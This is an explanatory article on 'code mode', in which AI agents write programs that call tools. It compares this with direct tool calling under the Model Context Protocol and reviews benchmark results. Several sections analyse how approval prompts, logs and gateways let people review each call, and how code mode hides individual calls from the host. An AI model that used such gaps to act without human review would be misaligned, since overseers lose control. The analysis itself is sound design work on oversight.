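# Code mode: AI agents that write programs to call tools, and what people can still see of each call

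## How an agent calls a tool, and where a person can step in

In code mode, an AI model uses other software by writing a short program. The program carries out a series of actions in outside services, and the model reads only what the program prints. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, named the pattern in September 2025, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the same idea two months later. In the older method, direct tool calling, the model requests one or more specific actions, the software around it runs them, and the model receives the results before it continues. That software can stop at each request and ask a person for permission. People who build agents disagree about how much of this control remains when a program makes the requests.

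A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. *Code Mode*, the post by Varda and Pai that introduced Cloudflare's version, describes tokens as words, syllables, punctuation marks or other components of text. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and any documents all have to fit in that window.

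On its own, a model can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the user then has to carry out the steps the model lists, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email, while the model guesses at what happened. Tools spare the user this work. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as a database search or a command that sends a message, that the model can request by name. An agent is a model that works on a task by requesting tools and using the results to choose its next step, often over many rounds. The host application, such as a chat program or code editor, is the software around the model that receives its requests, runs the tools and shows prompts to the user.

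### One tool call, step by step

Varda and Pai give the example of a user who has connected an agent to a weather service and asks about the weather in Austin, Texas. The model first writes an ordinary sentence saying that it will use the service. It then emits a special token, which corresponds to no text, to mark the start of a tool call. Next it writes a short message in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. The message contains the tool's name, `get_current_weather`, and one argument, the location "Austin, TX, USA". Another special token marks the end of the call.

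At the closing token, the software that runs the model pauses generation, parses the message, and passes it to the host application separately from the prose. The host application calls the weather service and gets back a record of 93 degrees Fahrenheit and sunny. It returns that record between another pair of special tokens, and generation resumes. The model reads the record as it reads a user's message, except that the special tokens identify it as a tool's result, since users cannot produce them. The model can then answer the user or request another tool, which restarts the cycle.

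The model never contacted the weather service. It wrote a request as text, which the host application could have discarded. The text was complete before anything ran, so a person or a filter could have inspected the tool's name and every argument first. If the friendly sentence before the request describes it badly, the host application still runs the request as written.

### The Model Context Protocol

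Traditionally, a developer connecting a host application to an outside service, such as a weather service, had to write code for that specific service. Each service handled connection, documentation and permissions a little differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides a common way to handle all three. Varda and Pai point out that an agent can now use a service even if the developers of each have never heard of the other.

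Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. When the editor connects to Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, it creates a client, a component that maintains that one connection. Sentry's side of the connection is a server. If the editor also connects to a server that reads local files, it creates a second client.

The host requests a list of the server's tools through the client. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does, and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The overview's weather tool, `weather_current`, requires a location as text and accepts an optional choice of metric, imperial or kelvin units. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined list to the model, which relies on the descriptions to pick a tool. To run a tool, the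 host sends the server a message with the tool's name and arguments.

MCP also standardises authorisation, the step in which a user gives an application access to an account. This happens outside the text that the model reads and writes. Authorisation is separate from approval of a particular action. A user who signs in to a mail service chooses which mailbox the agent may use, and perhaps whether it may send as well as read, but has not agreed to any particular email.

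The MCP standard is now used widely enough for its rules on human control to matter. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of people involved, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but Anthropic also reports that millions of people use the listed servers every day.

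In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host is responsible for users' consent. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see inside other servers. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's decisions, so only the host can show a person a request along with the reason for it.

### The approval prompt

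An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an action before it happens. It can appear after the model has finished its request and before the host application runs the tool.

*Tool Approvals*, a page in the AI SDK toolkit's documentation for agent developers, describes how a person can approve or refuse a tool call. By default, a tool that the toolkit can execute runs as soon as the model calls it, without a prompt to the user. A developer who wants a check attaches a rule to the tool, which can let the call run normally, approve it automatically, deny it automatically or refer it to a person. If the rule refers a shell command to a person, the toolkit returns an approval request instead of running the command. The host application shows the request to the user, records the answer in the conversation and calls the model again. The command runs if the user approved it. Otherwise, the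 model receives the refusal and can respond to it. The documentation suggests also instructing the model not to retry, because it may otherwise request the same action again.

Developers using the toolkit can add a signature that ties each approval to the exact tool name, call identifier and arguments. If anyone alters one of these afterwards, the approval is no longer valid. Without the signature, someone who controls the user's side of the connection could forge an approval for a call that nobody had reviewed.

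The developer decides what the person sees. A full prompt would show `get_current_weather` and "Austin, TX, USA" for the weather request, or the recipient and text for an email. MCP's maintainers advise that applications show a tool's inputs before the call goes out, so that users can notice private data leaving by accident or through an attack. The sample interface in the AI SDK's documentation shows only a reason, if the developer has supplied one, and two buttons marked "Approve" and "Deny". A developer who copied this sample unchanged would have users approving shell commands that they could not see.

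Even a full prompt can't prove what a tool will do, because whoever wrote the server supplies the tool's name and description, and the arguments show only what the host is about to send. MCP's maintainers warn that hosts should not trust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server.

Few applications ask for approval of every tool call. Many let users approve a tool in advance or turn the prompts off. Developers can also set thresholds. In one AI SDK example, a rule blocks payments by anyone who is not an administrator, allows an administrator's small payments, and refers amounts above 1,000 to a person. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals* describes a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers. The gateway holds the first call to a sensitive tool and notifies designated approvers by email or a messaging service. Once a person approves, calls to that tool succeed for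 a set period without anyone having to check each call's arguments. After that, the gateway requires a new approval.

Even before code mode, people could not always see each call. When an agent calls tools directly, the host application can prompt the user at every call, but developers and users decide how often it does. Users may not read the prompts that do appear.

The server can also start a check of its own. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail replies to a call with a notice that it requires input (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the maintainers' release post that the company's tools could use this to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would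 delete data. The check works only if the server's developer anticipated the danger and the host application can put the question to a user.

### The human-in-the-loop recommendation

The tools page in the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from November 2024, advises applications to keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, show a visible sign when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. The page also advises them to log tool use for later audit.

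The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed much of how clients and servers communicate, but its *Tools* page repeats the recommendation in the same terms. The recommendation also appears in the draft of the next version on the project's official site. That version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol specification uses "SHOULD", in capitals, throughout its guidance on keeping a human in the loop. It adopts the fixed meanings that internet standards give such words. "MUST" states a requirement, while "SHOULD" states a recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The maintainers use "MUST" elsewhere on the same page, for example to require servers to validate the inputs to their tools.

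The specification's overview includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", which was also in the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). Taken alone, this is stricter than the page on tools, but it is best read as a statement of what the maintainers want from hosts. The "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's own convention only capitalised words carry the formal meaning. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, and it only recommends that developers build consent into their applications.

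The protocol's page on tools also leaves developers free to choose any interface, so they can prompt the user for every call, give one tool standing permission, or put a team of approvers behind a gateway. An application that never asks for approval departs from the recommendation, but its calls still work. The message that reaches the server contains the tool's name, its arguments and some technical details about the client. It has no field for a person's approval, so the server's operator cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the call.

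### Two costs of calling tools directly

Developers turned to code mode because direct calling sends too much text through the model, not because of anything in these rules on consent. MCP's maintainers acknowledge this complaint in the protocol's *client best practices*, their advice to people who build host applications.

Part of that text is tool definitions. The model can only request a tool whose name, description and input schema it has read, so a simple host application loads every definition from every connected server at the start of each conversation. This is harmless with a handful of tools, but the definitions of hundreds of tools from dozens of servers can fill most of the context window before the model reads the user's first message, even though it will need only a few of them.

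Intermediate results account for the rest. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a report of 10,000 tokens from one service to another. The report enters the context window as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it out again, token by token, as an argument of the second. The job takes about 20,000 tokens, although the user didn't want the model to do anything with the contents. Varda and Pai object to using a neural network to copy data this way, which wastes time and energy as well as tokens.

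The waste grows when a task needs only a small part of what a tool returns. In the maintainers' example, an agent must find all the errors a system logged in the past hour and file a ticket for each distinct one. Under direct calling, thousands of log entries pass through the model's context. The model has to pick out the duplicates by reading, then write a separate request for each ticket.

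## How code mode works in Cloudflare's and Anthropic's designs

In code mode, the model writes a program to do this copying and sorting. In 2024, academic researchers proposed CodeAct, a system in which agents act by writing code. Cloudflare and Anthropic later applied the idea to MCP, whose servers already describe their tools in a form that software can turn into code.

### Cloudflare's version of September 2025

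An MCP tool is a function with documentation attached, and Varda and Pai saw no need to present it to the model in a special format. Cloudflare's Agents SDK is a kit for developers who build agents. When such an agent connects to an MCP server in code mode, the SDK fetches the server's schema and writes an equivalent interface in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which the programmer declares what kind of data each function takes and returns. The weather tool from the Austin example would come out roughly like this:

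```typescript
interface GetCurrentWeatherInput {
  /** City, state and country */
  location: string;
}

declare const codemode: {
  /** Get the current weather for a place. */
  get_current_weather: (input: GetCurrentWeatherInput) => Promise<any>;
};
```

The tool's description has become a comment, and its input schema has become a type. The model can read both like the documentation of any code library.

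The generated interface can be vague about what a tool returns. Varda and Pai's example is a server with four tools, most of them for searching the documentation and code of the Agents SDK. The interface defines the inputs precisely. The code search, for example, takes a query and an optional page number, with 30 results to a page. But the interface allows any output, so a model writing a program against such a tool doesn't know which fields the result will contain. With direct calling, the model would see the result before having to use it, but in code mode it has to guess or first run a small program that prints one result.

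The host application puts the whole interface into the model's context window and offers the model a single tool, which runs TypeScript code. The model calls this tool with a program as the argument. Because this is an ordinary tool call, the host can show the program to a person and wait for an answer before running it.

The program then runs in an isolate, a separate JavaScript environment inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs a few megabytes of memory. Containers, which developers often use to sandbox untrusted code, need far more of both. Cloudflare can therefore create a new isolate for every program and throw it away afterwards. Nothing carries over from one program to the next unless the first one printed it or stored it through a tool.

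Cloudflare's platform for running customers' code had always used isolates, but customers had to upload code in advance for Cloudflare to deploy around the world. For code mode, the company added a way to load a program on demand, where the agent is already running.

The isolate has no internet access. JavaScript's usual commands for opening a connection, `fetch()` and `connect()`, produce errors, and the program can reach the outside world only through the functions in the interface. These functions use what Cloudflare calls bindings, live objects that the host application places in the sandbox. Bindings also serve as a safety measure.

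When the program calls `codemode.get_current_weather`, the sandbox sends the tool's name and arguments to the host application. The host finds the MCP server that offers the tool, adds the user's access key, and forwards the request. The host then returns the result to the sandbox, and the program continues. The key never enters the sandbox, so the program cannot print it or send it elsewhere.

The program reports its results with `console.log()`, JavaScript's command for printing text. When the program finishes, the host collects the printed text and gives it to the model as the result of the one tool call. Any record that the program fetched but did not print or store is lost when the isolate is discarded.

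In this design, the host application still receives every call separately, with its actual arguments, although the model no longer sees them. Varda and Pai describe the host passing each call straight to its server. Cloudflare later added a system that can hold a call for approval.

Cloudflare's first version dealt with only one of the two problems with direct calling. It kept intermediate results out of the context window, but the host still loaded every tool's definition at the start, now in TypeScript instead of JSON. Varda and Pai suggested that agents might later search the interface and read only the parts they needed.

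### Anthropic's version of November 2025

Anthropic proposed a way to do this in *Code execution with MCP*, a post that also cites Cloudflare's findings. Software turns each tool into a small TypeScript file and groups the files by server. A folder called `servers` might contain one folder for Google Drive and another for Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The agent lists the folders, picks those that look relevant, and opens only the files it needs.

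*Code execution with MCP*, Willison's (2025) note on the post, reproduces one of these files. Its function, `getDocument`, takes a document's identifier and returns the document's content. The function simply passes the request to the MCP server. The file uses no tokens until the agent opens it. Anthropic also describes an alternative, a search tool that returns the definitions matching a word such as "salesforce". The agent can choose how much detail to get, from names alone to full schemas.

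In Anthropic's main example, a user asks the agent to take a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce. The program makes one call to fetch the transcript, stores it as `transcript`, and makes a second call that passes `transcript` to Salesforce as the notes of a record.

A program can also reduce the data before the model reads it. In Anthropic's example, an agent needs the pending orders from a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows. The program fetches all the rows, keeps the pending orders and prints the first five. The model reads only those five, which should be enough for it to see whether the filter worked.

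The computer also runs loops and conditions. Suppose an agent has to wait for a message in Slack, a workplace chat service, announcing that a software deployment has finished. With direct calling, the agent requests the channel's messages, reads them, requests a pause and starts again. A program can check and wait in a loop. Each check is a simple comparison that the computer makes without waiting for the model to generate text. The number of calls depends on when the deployment ends, so nobody can tell from the program how many there will be.

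Anthropic's design gives programs a file system, which Cloudflare's isolates do not have. An agent can write intermediate results to a file and resume from there later. It can also save a working program as a function and call it by name the next time. If the agent adds a file of written instructions, the function becomes part of what Anthropic calls a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a model can consult. When a later program calls a saved function, a person who wants to know which tools that call uses has to open the saved file as well.

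Calls pass through the host application in this design too, and Anthropic uses this to protect private data. In one example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The host's MCP client replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model can read them. When the program passes a placeholder to Salesforce, the client looks up the real value and substitutes it. The client can do this only because it handles the arguments and result of each call.

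Willison thought the design was sound but pointed out that Anthropic had published no code for it. Developers had to build the sandbox themselves, monitor the programs running in it, and limit the resources those programs could use. Anthropic acknowledges that calling tools directly avoids this work. It has since offered developers its own version, called programmatic tool calling.

### An invented example: refunds for late deliveries

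The following example is invented. A shop's agent has three tools, `list_orders`, `get_delivery` and `refund_order`. An employee asks it to refund every September order that arrived late. The shop had 200 orders that month, and 37 of them arrived after the promised date. In code mode, the model could write this program:

```typescript
const orders = await codemode.list_orders({ month: "2026-09" });
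let refunded = 0;

for (const order of orders) {
  const delivery = await codemode.get_delivery({ orderId: order.id });

  if (delivery.arrivedOn > order.promisedFor) {
    await codemode.refund_order({ orderId: order.id, amount: order.total });
    refunded += 1;
  }
}

console.log(`Checked ${orders.length} orders and refunded ${refunded}.`);
```

`await` makes the program wait for a tool's result before it continues. The program has three call sites, places in its text where it calls a tool. The first, `list_orders`, runs once. The second, `get_delivery`, runs inside the loop, once for each of the 200 orders. The third, `refund_order`, runs only when the condition above it is true, which happens 37 times. The three call sites therefore produce 1 + 200 + 37 = 238 calls.

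| Stage | Direct tool calling | Code mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the orders | The model requests `list_orders` and reads 200 records | The program calls `list_orders` and keeps the records in the sandbox |
| Check the deliveries | The model writes 200 requests and reads 200 results | The program calls `get_delivery` 200 times |
| Decide which were late | The model compares the dates as it reads | The computer compares the dates at the `if` line |
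| Pay the refunds | The model writes 37 requests, each with an order number and an amount | The program calls `refund_order` 37 times |
| Answer the employee | The model draws on all the records in its context window | The model draws on one printed line |

Under direct calling, how many turns the model needs depends on how it groups its requests. If it makes them one at a time, it needs 239 turns, including one to answer the employee. If it groups them as far as possible, it needs four: one for the list, one for all the delivery checks, one for all the refunds and one for the answer. Either way, it writes every request and reads every result. In code mode it needs two turns, one for the program and one for the answer, or perhaps three if it first needs to find out that the delivery date is in a field called `arrivedOn`.

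Under direct calling, the model's refund request already includes the specific details. The host application might receive a request to refund 64.90 euros for order 10482, and can show a person exactly that. A host that allowed lookups without asking and sought approval only for refunds would show 37 prompts, or one list of 37 refunds.

Before a code mode program runs, its text contains `order.id` and `order.total` in place of the real order numbers and amounts. Those values aren't available until the program has fetched the orders, and the number 37 is unknown until it has checked the last delivery. In the two 2025 designs, the host receives each refund with its real values, but only once the program is running.

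The program may also stop halfway. The current version of Cloudflare's kit for code mode gives a program 30 seconds by default. If each delivery check takes a fifth of a second, 200 checks in a row take 40 seconds. If the limit includes time spent waiting for tools, the program would stop with only some of the refunds paid. It would never reach its last line, so the model would not get even a count of the refunds. The developer could raise the limit, or the model could write a program that sends all the delivery checks at once, in which case the host application would receive 200 calls almost simultaneously.

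A successful run also leaves the model with little detail. If the employee then asks which customers were refunded, the model has only the two totals. It would have to run a second program to find out, unless the first one had printed the order numbers.

### Running the program on the server

Both 2025 designs require a sandbox on the agent's side, which many host applications lack. On 20 February 2026, according to its blog listing, Cloudflare announced an MCP server that runs the programs itself. Any host application that can call ordinary MCP tools can use it without changes.

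The server covers Cloudflare's entire API, the interface that customers' software uses to manage their websites, security settings and stored data. The API has more than 2,500 endpoints, each for a particular kind of request, such as one for a site's firewall rules. Matt Carey (2026) explains in *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens* that the server offers just two tools, `search` and `execute`, each of which takes JavaScript code as its only argument.

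The definitions of these two tools occupy about 1,000 tokens, however many endpoints Cloudflare adds. A separate tool for every endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens by Carey's count, more than the most advanced models could read at once. Both figures are Cloudflare's own measurements, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches Code Mode MCP Server to Optimize Token Usage* (2026) reports them as such. By October 2026 Cloudflare had added a third tool, `docs`, for searching its documentation, and still put the total at roughly 1,000 tokens.

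Carey's example is a request to protect a website's server from a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood it with traffic. The agent first reads in Cloudflare's documentation that it needs firewall rules and attack-protection rules. It then calls `search` with a program that filters a formal description of the whole API for the endpoints that handle those two kinds of rule. The program returns ten operations, four that read settings and six that change them. In a second search, the agent looks in the definition of one operation for the exact names of the available rule types.

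The agent then uses `execute` to run one program that lists the rules already in place and another that fetches both the attack protection and firewall settings. The API description stays on the server, and the model receives only the parts that its programs return.

A host application would see four tool calls here, two to `search` and two to `execute`. All four programs only read information, but the agent would use the same `execute` tool to change a firewall rule. A host that remembers permissions by tool name can't distinguish these uses. If a user gives `execute` standing permission after approving a harmless lookup, that permission covers every operation the user's authorisation allows. Users choose the limits of that authorisation when they connect to the server.

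Moving the sandbox also changes where the individual calls go. In the 2025 designs, they all come back to the host application. With Cloudflare's server, the host sends a program and gets back its output, while the individual calls stay on the server. Suppose the shop in the refund example rented its order system from a company that offered code mode this way. The shop's host application would send one request to `execute` and get back one line of text. It could block the whole program before sending it, but it could not log the 37 refunds individually or hold one back.

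Cloudflare's developer guide, *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, makes the server's developer responsible for checking permissions and obtaining any necessary approval before a call changes anything. These checks can go in the code of each tool or in the function that forwards requests. Approvals are awkward to handle on the server, however, because under MCP's architecture a server cannot read the whole conversation. The order system would have a refund request without the employee's instruction to compare it with. The host application has the instruction but does not receive the separate refund requests.

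The guide also describes a simpler pattern for servers with a manageable number of tools. The developer wraps an existing server so that it offers a single tool called `code`, whose description contains the TypeScript interface for all the others. This resembles the September 2025 version, but the sandbox runs on the server. In the guide's sample program, the agent lists all active projects, fetches the tasks in each one, and returns the tasks that are blocked. The host application makes one call. Inside the sandbox, the program makes one call to list the projects and another for each active project, so the host cannot determine the total in advance.

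Running code on the server has a further drawback when a task involves several companies' services, and Carey acknowledges that agents rarely work with just one service. A program on Cloudflare's server can combine operations in Cloudflare's API, but an agent copying a result from there to another company's server must pass it through the model again. The definitions of the other server's tools also take up space in the context window.

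### Code mode in Cloudflare's portals

Cloudflare offers companies a way around this with its MCP server portals. A portal is a single address where a company's employees can reach up to 80 MCP servers, and administrators choose which tools the portal offers. When code mode is on, the portal replaces all these tools with two of its own, one for searching the tools and one for running code. The programs run in isolates on Cloudflare's network. They can call tools on several connected servers, so data can move from one company's service to another's without entering the model's context window.

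In March 2026 Cloudflare announced, in *Code mode for MCP server portals*, that code mode was on by default on all portals. However, an employee's application used it only if it added `?codemode=search_and_execute` to the portal's address when it connected.

Cloudflare has since given administrators four settings for code mode, which its documentation page *MCP server portals* (updated October 2026) calls "off", "opt-in", "on by default" and "enforced". A portal starts with "opt-in", which keeps code mode off unless the application requests it. Under "on by default", code mode is on unless the application declines it. Under "enforced", the application cannot decline it, and every request to a connected server's tools has to go through a program.

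The two optional settings are useful for host applications that run code mode themselves. If such an application connected to a portal that also used code mode, the model would have to write a program that passed a second program to one of the portal's tools. For a similar reason, Cloudflare does not support connecting a portal to servers that have their own code mode switched on.

The employee's host application does not receive the individual calls, but they pass through the portal, which the company's administrators control. Cloudflare logs the requests that agents make with a portal's tools, and the log in its dashboard shows the time, the server, the tool, the duration and whether the server responded successfully. If Cloudflare treats calls from generated code like any others, the refund program would leave 37 entries for `refund_order`. An administrator could see that the agent had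 made 37 refunds, but not which orders it had refunded or for how much, because those fields do not include a call's arguments.

Administrators can get more detailed logs by sending the portal's traffic through Cloudflare's Gateway, a filtering service. Gateway can also inspect each request and block those that contain, for example, passwords or financial information. The agent then receives an error instead of the tool's result. Gateway applies the administrators' rules without prompting anyone about the individual call.

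## The case for code mode: fewer tokens and often better results

Supporters of code mode argue that models write programs better than they write tool calls. They also say that a program can move data between services with fewer tokens and fewer mistakes than a model that has to read the data and write it out again. Researchers tested the idea before Cloudflare named it, and later studies have measured its effects, which vary a good deal with the model and the task.

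### CodeAct and the argument from training data

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which models request tools by writing Python code. The paper compared CodeAct across 17 models with the two formats agents commonly used at the time, JSON and text in a fixed layout.

One experiment allowed only one call per task, so loops and variables couldn't help, and the results mainly showed how well each model could write calls in each format. Code produced the most correct calls for eight of the 17 models. Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, got 38.1% of its calls right in Python and only 8.5% in JSON. But it also got 37.3% right in the text format, so the problem was specific to JSON. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 did better in JSON, with 82.7% against 76.7% in code. Wang and colleagues suspected that companies had trained their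 closed models specifically on JSON.

A harder test had 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning, most of which needed several calls to several tools. Code had or tied for the highest success rate with 12 of the 17 models. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON. Six of the eight open models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in any format, so most of the useful evidence came from the closed models.

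All 17 models are now obsolete, but advocates still use Wang and colleagues' explanation that models are trained on a great deal of code. Varda and Pai point out that this training data includes code from millions of open-source projects. The special tokens that mark a tool call never occur in ordinary text, so developers have to train models to use them with made-up examples. Varda and Pai compare making a model use tool calls to giving Shakespeare a month of Mandarin lessons and then asking him to write a play in Mandarin.

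Varda and Pai also argue that developers of MCP servers are under pressure to offer simplified versions of their services, because models struggle to choose among many complicated tools. Yet the same models seem to cope well when they write code for the full version that human programmers use. Varda and Pai report that their own agents handled more tools, and more complex ones, when the tools were presented as TypeScript. They published no measurements, and they qualify their explanation with "perhaps" at the top of their post but state it as fact further down.

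The training-data explanation is plausible, but CodeAct's results only partly support it. If GPT-4 could learn JSON calls well enough to do better with them than with code on simple tasks, developers can fix a shortage of natural examples with more training.

### Illustrations and measurements of the savings

The argument about copying doesn't depend on how a model was trained. Anthropic estimates that an agent copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting into Salesforce could use an extra 50,000 tokens if it calls the tools directly. A longer document might not fit in the context window, which would make the agent fail. Anthropic also says that models may make more mistakes when they copy large or complicated data, though it gives no error rate.

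Direct calling is also slower. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), which announced programmatic tool calling, reports that each extra turn takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. A program that makes 20 calls saves at least 19 of those turns.

The announcement gives the example of a manager who wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. A program adds up each person's 50 to 100 expenses for the quarter and prints only the two or three names that are over budget. Anthropic says this reduces 200 kilobytes of records to 1 kilobyte, although earlier in the example it puts the records at upwards of 50 kilobytes. These numbers are illustrative and are not test results.

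The same goes for the best-known figure in favour of code mode, a drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), which comes from Anthropic's November 2025 post. The larger number is for an agent that loads every tool definition at the start, and the smaller is for one that opens only the definitions it needs. Anthropic constructed the example and describes no experiment behind it. Carey's figures for Cloudflare's API come from a real count, but they cover only tool definitions, not all the tokens an agent uses to finish a job.

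Both comparisons also include a saving that an agent can get without code mode. Anthropic offers a search tool that loads tool definitions on demand, while the model still calls tools directly. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cuts the context used before work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It also helped models pick the right tool. In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. A fair test would therefore compare code mode with an agent that already searches for its tools.

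The savings were smaller when Anthropic measured complete tasks. On complex research tasks, programmatic tool calling reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding information in internal documents, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation for developers, has newer figures:

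| Workload | Effect on tokens or cost | Effect on results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project-management agent with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | Accuracy unchanged |
| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost | Scores unchanged |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20 to 40% fewer tokens | Not reported |

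Input tokens are the text a model reads. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each turn needs only one or two calls, made one after the other, so a program has nothing to loop over and little to filter. The model still has to write the program and the sandbox has to start, which explains the overhead.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and identifies the model only as a production version of Claude. It also published a result unfavorable to its own feature, which is some reason to trust the others. The figures from customers' requests are harder to interpret because developers who turn the feature on have probably chosen work that suits it. All of these savings are far below 98.7%, and there is better evidence for expecting a reduction of about a third on suitable work.

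### Correct calls across 14 models

Using fewer tokens helps only if the calls are correct. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct calling, in which the model writes JSON requests, with code mode, in which it writes a Python script. The comparison used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that gives a model a request and a set of functions and checks whether it calls the right functions with the right arguments. The researchers, who work for the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested five Anthropic and nine OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026.

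Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest, scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with code. Part of that gain comes from its low JSON score, which was below the 81.9% scored by GPT-4o, the oldest model tested. None of the five Anthropic models did worse with code, but their gains were modest, ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.8 to 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each score has a margin of error of four or five points, and Patel and colleagues don't claim that the difference for any single model is statistically significant.

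The losses were larger than the gains. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0% with code, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Although the instructions told them to use real line breaks in their scripts, all three models often wrote a backslash and the letter n instead, which programmers use to represent a line break inside a piece of text. Python treated this as an error, and the whole script failed.

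Because of these three models, the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%). The other 11 averaged 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON, though excluding the three models that did worse with code biases this comparison in its favor. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but this doesn't quite fit their results. GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026 and failed, while the smaller GPT-5-nano from August 2025 did not. Developers considering code mode would do better to test the particular model than to rely on its release date.

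Code also did worse on tasks that need several independent calls, where its advocates would expect it to do well. In the two categories of such tasks, the average was 85.5% with JSON and 71.4% with code. The faulty line breaks account for much of this gap, because a script with several calls usually needs several lines. Code did better in the largest category, 96 tasks based on real users' questions, with 83.0% compared to 73.1% for JSON.

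A separate test used 32 tasks that needed many more calls, between 7 and 48 independent ones each. Code matched or beat JSON for 13 of the 14 models. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code, because with JSON it began to leave out calls once a task needed more than 13. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 even larger tasks, it made every JSON call on tasks that needed up to 70 but failed all the tasks that needed 100. With code, it still made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol could write 100 JSON requests without leaving any out, so the limit depends on the model. Such a limit would matter in the invented refund example, where a model that grouped its requests would have to write 200 delivery checks in one turn.

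In these tests, code mode used more tokens than JSON until a task reached about 26 calls, because its instructions were longer. At 48 calls, code mode used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. The crossover would probably come much earlier in real work, because Patel and colleagues used stubs, stand-in functions that contact no service and return their own arguments. The models therefore never received a long record or a large table, and advocates say code mode saves tokens mainly by keeping such results out of the context window.

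The stubs also weaken the researchers' test of chains, in which each call needs the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2% on these, and most models finished in about half the time. But a stub for the circumference of a circle returns only the radius, so the model had to calculate the circumference in its script before making the next call. The test therefore shows little about whether a model could use a real tool's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1% on chains, which contradicts the paper's claim that all five Anthropic models held up in every additional test.

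JSON was still more accurate than code on average, by 81.3% to 78.1%, after Patel and colleagues added irrelevant functions until each model had 128 to choose from. They present code as robust because its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points while JSON's fell by 2.3, but code had started from a much lower level on these tasks. They also tested, only as a point of reference, an arrangement in which models looked for their tools in files, broadly as Anthropic had suggested in 2025. Accuracy there fell by 32 points when they added the irrelevant functions, which suggests that finding tools can be harder than calling them.

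### Whole tasks in a simulated company

Rai (2026), an independent researcher, tested agents on complete tasks with tools that returned data in *Beyond Plain MCP*. Rai built a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools for jobs such as billing, stock control and customer support. After each task, software checked whether the agent had done the job by using the company's records rather than the agent's own report. Rai registered the main comparisons and froze the software before the final test, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

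The test used 119 tasks and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba, Gemma-4-26B from Google and Nemotron-3-Nano from Nvidia. With direct calling, each model had all 42 tool definitions in its context window. In code mode, it could search for tools and run up to three programs.

| Model | Success, direct calling | Success, code mode | Tokens per task, direct calling | Tokens per task, code mode |
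| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.857 | 0.992 | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma | 0.866 | 0.891 | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron | 0.361 | 0.555 | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Rai's main measure combined success with cost:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

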